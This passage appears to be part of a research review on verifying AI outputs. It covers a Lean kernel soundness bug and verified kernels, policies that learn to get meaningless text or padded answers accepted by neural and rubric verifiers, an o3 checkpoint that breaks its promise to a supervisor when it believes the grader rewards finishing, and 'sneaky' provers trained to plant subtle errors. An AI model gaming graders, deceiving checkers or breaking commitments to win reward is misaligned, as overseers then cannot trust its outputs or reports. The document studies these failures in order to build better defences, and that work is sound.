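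The claim about independent checkers is the weakest part of this argument. Nanoda caught the 2022 arithmetic bug, and two days after Paulson's post de Moura reported that it had caught all the mistakes found with OpenAI's help. A fairer summary is that a second checker has helped several times and failed once, when it was out of date. De Moura also defends stored proofs, arguing that they let the kernel run in its own process, away from any code the prover supplies. An LCF kernel, by contrast, shares a process with untrusted tactics.

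Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size is harder to answer. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to anyone who cares most about soundness. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long. Building more into Lean's kernel has practical benefits, since it can evaluate recursive functions directly instead of deriving every step from axioms. But the July bug was in the kind of code that Paulson would move out of the kernel, and Lean's developers now partly agree with him. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and working on smaller ones.

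### Proving a kernel correct

The developers also verified a kernel without shrinking it first. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that versions of Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A collection that proves False has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one if set theory is consistent. This rules out every programming mistake that would make con-leche accept a proof of False, including mistakes nobody has thought to test for.

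The proof gives a guarantee against every prover, which no set of tests can, but the guarantee has conditions. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Other kernels can check it too. Nanoda, for example, accepts "con-leche", a 669-megabyte file among the Arena's valid proofs that is presumably this development.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, and the code that handles large numbers for it, could also contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron is a copy, like lean4lean, so it would be little help if the algorithm were wrong. But the algorithm already has a proof, and the remaining doubt is about the compiler, which con-ron replaces. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler and Rust's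 are very unlikely to have the same bug.

Lean now comes with Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command runs them all. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) records that by December 2026 an online version of Comparator was reporting six kernel checks for each proof. The difficulty now is scale. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels can't handle projects of this size.

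Adding more kernels also doesn't protect against faults elsewhere in Lean. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel. The security firm had found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

### A $256 bet

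In September 2026 two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof would soon fool Lean's experts. For the answer to be yes, all of this has to happen within a year:

- Someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that draws attention, for example by claiming a significant result.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Lean's chat forum.
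- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.

The researcher betting on yes works in both formal methods and cybersecurity, and bets this way mainly because of how AI models will be trained. Lean gives AI companies an automatic way to reward correct proofs, so they will train models against it, and models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. Human reviewers would then see proofs from models whose tricks had already passed a lot of automated checking. The researcher concedes that the Collatz disproof was not such a case, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it cheated.

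The programmer betting "no" writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, and also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating. The bettors disagree about how long a cheat could stay hidden. People can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel is likely to look wrong in at least one of them. For example, the malformed Collatz definition produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean source. A proof that passes Comparator also exists as a file of plain data, which experts can analyze without running any of the attacker's code.

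This argument seems strongest for short proofs. The programmer is more worried about a small exploit inside a very large proof, and AI now produces formal proofs much faster than people can review them. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that these aren't necessarily correct, but that the soundness bug doesn't make Lean's checks worthless. It recommends extra tests for AI-generated code, though in many cases nobody has run them systematically yet.

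### What a repair can guarantee

Once Gopinathan had the short proof of False, nobody had to argue about whether the kernel had made a mistake, because accepting such a proof is wrong under any reading of the rules. By contrast, if a language-model judge accepts a flawed essay, someone first has to show that it is flawed, and other readers may disagree.

The developers could then trace the error to a missing check and add it. The new check runs on every argument of that kind, so it blocks every proof that depended on the gap, including proofs nobody has written yet. The developers could also rerun the kernel on Mathlib to see whether the stricter version wrongly rejected anything. A neural judge has no missing line of code to find. Its developers can train it further on the essay it got wrong, but it may still accept a paraphrase, and the training may change its verdicts on essays it used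 to judge correctly.

The bug was fixed an hour after the report, and there was a report only because Kumar had published the proof. Someone who wanted to keep using the bug would have stayed quiet. Even then, a corrected kernel could later have rejected any stored proof that relied on it. Old verdicts from a neural judge can be rechecked too, but only with another judge whose own errors are unknown.

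## What reinforcement learning does to a trained verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by letting it attempt tasks and making the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. If a neural verifier supplies the scores, the policy learns to produce whatever answers the verifier accepts, even if they are wrong.

### The training loop

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each training step goes like this:

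1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

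False accepts matter most on questions that the policy can't yet solve. Suppose a question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, but the verifier accepts one of them. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven get about −0.35. This makes the policy more likely to write similar answers, which gives the verifier more chances to accept them. If the verifier had accepted six of the eight, each of those six would have had an advantage of only 0.54.

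Reinforcement learning also changes the verifier's false-accept rate. A verifier that accepts 1% of a model's wrong answers before the model is trained against it may accept nearly all of them afterwards, because the model has learned to write wrong answers that pass.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

This happened in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which compared verifiers for mathematics problems with known answers. The paper started with programs that use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, often because of formatting. For example, a rule may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The programs also rejected right answers more often when a stronger model had written them.

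To recover those answers, the researchers added a language model that judged only what the rules had rejected. They tested candidate models on a fixed set of rejected answers, using verdicts from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators, as the reference. An off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 49% of the correct answers, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning it for verification raised those figures to 62% and 73%.

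The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 when the off-the-shelf model was added. With the fine-tuned model, which had done better on the fixed test, the best checkpoint reached only 55.6.

For about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's for the same policy. Then the verifier's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier marked as correct.

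The off-the-shelf model was also vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues fed it one type of meaningless text directly, it accepted 24% of the samples, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. A third verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted 0.2%. When they trained a policy against it, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference. This verifier gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and they suggest that written reasoning gives a prover more to manipulate. That is plausible, but they trained a policy against only one verifier of this type.

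### Which mistakes a policy finds

The policy exploited the fine-tuned model but not the off-the-shelf one, although both accepted meaningless text. One possible reason is that a flaw can affect training only if the policy happens to write something that triggers it, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Before training, they measure how often the policy produces a certain kind of empty answer and how often the verifier accepts it, then multiply the two rates.

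Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 3% are wrong answers of kind A and the verifier accepts half of those, kind A is rewarded about 3.8 times per step. If 0.5% are wrong answers of kind B and the verifier accepts 90% of those, kind B is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. The policy should learn kind A first, even though the verifier is worse at rejecting kind B.

The test of this covered 36 main training runs, with seven verifiers and 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematics. Policies exploited the verifier in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer they exploited first was the one with the highest product. Choosing the kind that the verifier accepted most often would have predicted this correctly in only six.

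The runs included both of Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the off-the-shelf verifier in one of three. Yet the fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%. An ordinary test set consists of honest attempts, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how a verifier will judge text that nobody would submit in good faith.

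These experiments don't show how often a policy would find such flaws unaided. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers were of the 14 kinds, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Without these examples, no policy exploited its verifier within 300 steps. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might do so without them.

### Random and systematic errors

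Training can succeed despite many wrong verdicts if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the kind of error usually matters more than how common it is. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

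Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, a difference of 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 40%, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The difference is small but favors right answers, and the noise averages out over many samples. If both error rates are 50%, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, so the model can't learn from it to prefer right answers.

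In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar results for programming. The policy's peak score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% random errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30%.

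This tolerance has limits. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. The pattern of the noise also matters. Reversing 10% of rewards individually, rather than for whole groups of answers, lowered one policy's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Systematic false accepts can do far more damage, provided the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied them in isolation in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. One version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with the unaltered checker. When the word was "Certainly", final accuracy was 64.3%.

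The difference came from what the policy wrote along with the rewarded word. An answer that began with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem, so the policy kept some of its arithmetic ability. When it used the word "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. Rewarding "python" also reinforced making up output, and the policy lost the ability to solve the problems.

A lower false-accept rate didn't always improve training. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the truth, on either side. A narrower version accepted near misses on only one side, and so accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. Training with it gave worse results, apparently because the policy learned to miss in that direction.

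Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved much as usual. Soundness therefore matters more than completeness in training, because a policy can often learn to avoid false rejections but is not penalized for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematical tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

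### Two verifiers for medicine and science

Questions outside mathematics and code often have no correct answer to compare a response with. Developers write a rubric for each question, a weighted list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", and a language model acts as the verifier by deciding which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with two such verifiers. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

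Every 25 iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weaker verifier | Stronger verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
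| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still rising at the end, 0.316 |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker verifier, the panel judged that about two-thirds of what the policy was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The verifier's scores kept rising throughout the run, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

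The stronger verifier reduced exploitation but didn't end it. It gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, and they were wrong for much the same reasons. Often it gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In other cases it credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the specific point.

A better verifier also can't correct a bad rubric. After a policy was trained with the stronger verifier, frontier models judging with the medical rubrics preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. The rubrics were a weak specification because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding material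 raised the score more than leaving out errors did.

The panel is itself made of language models, so it may share some of the verifiers' mistakes. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Other evidence suggests that the choice of verifier often matters less than these results imply. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 verifiers. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per thousand medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. Policies trained with Gemma scored, on average, within about one point of those trained with the best verifier tested.

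Verifiers' agreement with the reference judges was informative, but it didn't reliably predict which verifier would train the better policy. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76. Gemma produced one of the best policies, while Qwen3 8B, training a copy of itself, produced one that scored below the untrained model.

The evidence shows that a developer can't use a test on fixed answers to predict whether training will ruin a neural verifier, though it doesn't show that training always does. Training moves the policy away from the kinds of answer that the test covered, in a direction partly determined by the verifier's errors.

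Plesner and colleagues used the same three reference judges both to measure agreement and to score the finished policies. If a policy learned to exploit a weakness that those judges shared with its verifier, their scores would not reveal it.

### An exact program as the reference

Using a task where a program can compute the true score of every answer removes that doubt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each decision depends on up to ten facts, including the user's role and the type of tool. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which facts determine each decision.

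Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain decisions by citing the facts behind them. Its true score rewarded both citing the facts that mattered and leaving out the others. They trained it with various flawed verifiers while the exact program scored every answer in the background. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. Extra facts never lowered the score under this test, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight facts when three were enough. If only those three were relevant, the true score would be about 0.55, while the flawed verifier would give full marks.

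By the end of one such run, the verifier's average score on new rule sets was 0.940. The true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact program with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Random noise, 5% per fact | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
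| Doesn't penalize irrelevant facts | 0.692 |
| Random noise, 15% per fact | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the facts are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Random noise, 30% per fact | 0.641 |

(Two figures are from two runs.)

Heavy noise lowered the true score as much as padding did. The noise could affect each of ten facts separately, so at 15% per fact, about 80% of answers had at least one scoring error. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that training tolerates noise. The noisy verifiers also gave low scores, so a developer would have noticed a problem, while the verifier that rewarded padding gave near-perfect scores.

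The language-model judge did no measurable harm, though this was only one run. The judge only identified which facts each explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from those. The result supports giving a neural verifier as little to decide as possible.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored answers too generously did more damage than those that scored them too harshly. They repeated the padding experiment in ten further runs with different models and software. The final score was lower than after training with the exact program every time, but by 0.017 to 0.096 rather than the original 0.218. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

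Even an exact check that covers only part of a task can expose exploitation. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to get AI agents to break their rules, with a language-model judge supplying part of the reward. One rule required agents to get confirmation before changing anything. During training, the number of violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but an exact program confirmed none of them.

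### Blocking one exploit at a time

Once developers discover an exploit, they can add a rule against it. The verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, combines exact checks with a language-model judge. A policy exploited an early version during training, and the developers added a check in response. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test cases, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone.

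Such a check blocks the exploit it was written for. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty answer, and in all four the policy then exploited a different kind. Their method, applied before training, correctly predicted which kind in three of the four. In the Lean repair, by contrast, one missing check accounted for every proof that used the gap. Adversarial training is meant to block more kinds of exploit by training the verifier on many attempts to fool it.

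Another option is to use a trusted verifier some of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the exact one on every tenth step. The policies that had stopped improving mostly recovered, but the one that had collapsed needed the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct work. For an open-ended task, the trusted verifier would presumably be a human expert, and training runs involve far too many answers for experts to judge half of them.

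### Learning to please the grader

The exploits described so far are specific habits that a policy learned because they were rewarded. Training can also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good behavior, it acts just like a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended.

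*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is influenced more by what its grader wants or by what its developer's leadership wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader wants, the grader's wishes are influencing the model more than the leadership's.

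The documents have to show a conflict between what graders like and what users like. A model that learned only that graders like a certain style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to be helpful.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

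| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It became mostly honest only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, even though, according to the same documents, the leadership preferred finishing the task.

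Tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and even EU law. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some coding tests and weak or uncertain on others, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The results also don't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

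If a policy has learned this general strategy, correcting the verifier may only change what the policy treats as required. Tests of its behavior also become harder to interpret. In the promise test, a developer whose grader visibly rewarded honesty would have seen the late checkpoint keep its promises 91% of the time, more often than the early one.

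## Training a small verifier against a deceptive prover

When a policy exploits its verifier during training, the developers learn of the flaw only after the policy has found it. They could instead train a prover to get wrong answers accepted, add those answers to the verifier's training data, and repeat. If the verifier eventually learns to reject the prover's wrong answers, it might deserve some trust, even though nobody can interpret its weights.

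### The game and who moves first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a game between two networks. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier reads the question (or as much of it as it can process) and the message, then gives a probability p that the answer is yes. Training minimizes a loss for each side:

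- The verifier's loss is −ln p if the true answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no.
- The prover's loss is −ln p in both cases.

If the true answer is yes, the prover and verifier have the same loss, so the prover does best by sending a proof that the verifier can check. If the true answer is no, the prover does best by deceiving the verifier. The first case pushes the pair towards completeness and the second towards soundness.

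Whether the game produces a real proof system depends on the order of play. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will choose the best response to it.

| Order of play | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then the question appears and the prover responds | The verifier is sound and complete |
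| Both commit at once, then the question appears | The verifier may be sound and complete, or may simply ignore the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The question appears before the verifier commits | The verifier gives a fixed answer and checks nothing |

The prover shouldn't go first, because its best strategy would then be to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the answers are yes. If the messages carry no information, the verifier gives yes a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If they are informative enough for the verifier to give yes a probability of 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20.

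Suppose the verifier goes first and commits to a rule that accepts valid proofs and nothing else. The prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever there is one, and the verifier makes no errors. A verifier with any worse rule could improve by switching to this one, so no worse rule can be an equilibrium. The argument assumes that the verifier can learn a perfect rule, and nobody knows whether a network that judges ordinary writing can do so.

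Anil and colleagues tried the game on small images that each contain one plus sign in one of two colors. The prover always argues for the same color. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when the plus was the color it argued for, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find.

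High accuracy in training could have meant that the verifier had learned to recognize the prover's habits instead of checking its claims. So Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier rejected every false claim in the first attack and 99% in the second. Another verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, rejected none. (These figures must be the share of false claims rejected, as the captions suggest. The paper's tables label them precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.) The researchers acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs could still exist.

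### OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) because they wanted solutions that people could check. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers had made it more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

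The data were grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. Half were used to train the prover and half to train the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

A single model played two provers, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it had to explain a correct solution. In the sneaky role, the prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and told the model not to point it out. Each round went like this:

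1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mix solutions from the original model with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Return the prover to its original weights and train it by reinforcement learning against this verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mix and start the next round.

"Correct" meant only that the final number was right, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning also counted.

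The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above or below the average for its batch:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average score, right answer | The difference | Minus the difference |
| Above-average score, wrong answer | Minus the difference | The difference |
| Average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

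The last row departs from the theory, under which a solution that matches the prover's role should always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, giving the verifier's score to solutions that matched the role and −2 to the rest. It worked less well, they suspect because the two provers quickly adopted different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. With the main reward, a very small classifier could distinguish the provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round. With the alternative reward, they stayed easy to distinguish.

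### How much harder the verifier became to fool

In at least the first few rounds, the verifier eventually scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Kirchner and colleagues therefore measured robustness by how many training steps an attacker needed to fool it. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with tools.

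The number of steps rose from round to round. It also rose for new attackers that played only the sneaky role or simply maximized the verifier's score, including attackers trained with a reward that the verifier's own training had not used. The verifier therefore became harder to fool in ways that its training data didn't directly cover, which matters because blocking one exploit at a time tends to push a policy towards another. But in a variant where every prover was rewarded only for high scores, the resulting verifiers were only sometimes more robust to other attacks.

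The verifier's size relative to the prover made a large difference. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. At a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in the last two cases.

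### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 raters made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, but they were less often correct than those of a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

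The sneaky prover's mistakes became more localized. One of its early solutions adds 45 and 90 to get 110, and later subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from later in training is about two roommates who have 1,150 square feet to paint with gallons that cover 400 each. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, and rounds up to four gallons. The true quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The remaining steps follow correctly from the error, and each roommate pays $100 instead of $75. In GPT-4's ratings, the worst part of a typical sneaky solution likewise stayed bad while the average part improved.

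People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten raters, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made the raters better, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could.

If the decline is real, training that makes a verifier more robust also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The method also needs known answers, because without them nobody can reward the sneaky prover for being wrong. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training on many subjects with known answers might carry over to subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

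### Guarantees at an ideal equilibrium

The original theory covers only a single message and a verifier that never errs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that if the verifier may err occasionally, an equilibrium no longer has to be a valid proof system, because the losses are averages over questions. A verifier that is always fooled on one question in a thousand has an average error of only 0.1%, but it isn't sound. In the paper's counterexample, one question is so common that the verifier does best by accepting most claims, true or false, to get that question right.

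Hammond and Adam-Day's alternative uses the worst case instead of the average. Let c be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and s its highest error rate on any false one. The verifier minimizes c + s and the prover minimizes c − s. They can exchange several messages, so the verifier can ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is approximately an equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

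"Valid" means only that c + s is less than 1. For example, a verifier that accepts every true claim and 90% of false ones is valid. Repeating the check with fresh randomness can then lower its error rate, as in the graph test.

Training a real network doesn't provide this guarantee. A finite dataset can't reveal the worst-case error, and minimizing the average error controls the worst case only if the problem is regular enough. An adversary that searches for the hardest questions could help, but the theory requires one that can produce any possible question.

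The other difficulty is finding the equilibrium. The methods that Hammond and Adam-Day discuss converge only to a local one, where neither network can improve by changing its weights slightly. The verifier may then be sound against every prover similar to the one it trained with but fail against a very different one. Even the local guarantee requires calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier, which is impractical for large networks. Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training methods in their experiments.

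In one of these, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every form of interaction gave better accuracy than a verifier trained alone, by around 11% for the best two. But part of the lone verifier's original disadvantage came from a flaw in the training method that made it reject too often, and it improved a great deal when the researchers corrected the flaw.

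To approximate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each verifier ten times on every program and counted the programs it got wrong all ten times. Interaction reduced this number in most cases. This count is a better test of soundness than average accuracy, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers from training. They say their methods, in their current form, shouldn't be taken to guarantee safety.

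### What data a perfect record requires

A deceptive prover could give the verifier examples of faults to learn from. To learn a verifier that never accepts a faulty solution, the learning-theory method of Balcan and colleagues may need about as many examples as there are candidate verifiers, because correct solutions reveal little about where the faults are.

Suppose solutions come in 1,000 equally common kinds, exactly one of which is faulty, and each of 1,000 candidate verifiers rejects a different kind. The training data contain only correct solutions. After 250 examples, at least 750 kinds remain unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. Whatever the learning method, a verifier that accepts at least half of all correct solutions must accept at least 250 of the unseen kinds, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting the faulty kind.

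Balcan and colleagues describe two situations in which far less data is enough:

- **The learner sees every correct solution to each training problem.** Any departure from these solutions then counts as an error, so the learner can generate its own faulty examples. If a problem has one correct solution of 20 steps, with 50 possible steps at each point, that solution yields 20 × 49 = 980 faulty examples.
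- **The candidates have a helpful structure.** Suppose there are 30 axioms, and each candidate verifier allows a different subset of them. There are about a billion candidates, but the learner can simply allow the axioms it has seen in correct solutions. The data it needs grow with 30, not with a billion.

In the first situation, if each problem has only one correct solution, a verifier that rejects the first wrong step can also be used to solve the problem. One tries each of the 50 possible steps until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for the next step, which takes at most 1,000 checks in total. Learning to verify is then about as hard as learning to solve, so a small verifier has no advantage over the prover. It can regain an advantage if it only has to reject complete solutions that are faulty.

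In both situations, the candidates are assumed to include a "correct" verifier, meaning one that agrees with the source of the correct solutions. That verifier may therefore reject valid solutions of a kind the source never produces.

A deceptive prover can supply the faulty solution that was missing from the example with 1,000 kinds. One such solution, labeled as faulty, would identify the right verifier. But a prover that tries the kinds in random order needs about 500 attempts to find one, and someone has to label each attempt. The search saves effort only if the prover is better than random at choosing which kinds to try. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether interaction with a prover can get around their lower bound.

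### Verifiers without any training

The experiments in *Trust but Verify* use frozen language models, so neither the prover nor the verifier is trained for the game. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The paper treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed its choice.

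| Prover and verifier | Test | Share accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
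| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On the harder test, answers that Haiku accepted were more likely to be wrong. The paper attributes this to Haiku challenging claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't evaluate. The paper presents this reversal as a warning sign that a user can detect without knowing the right answers. That seems mistaken, because calculating either accuracy figure requires them.

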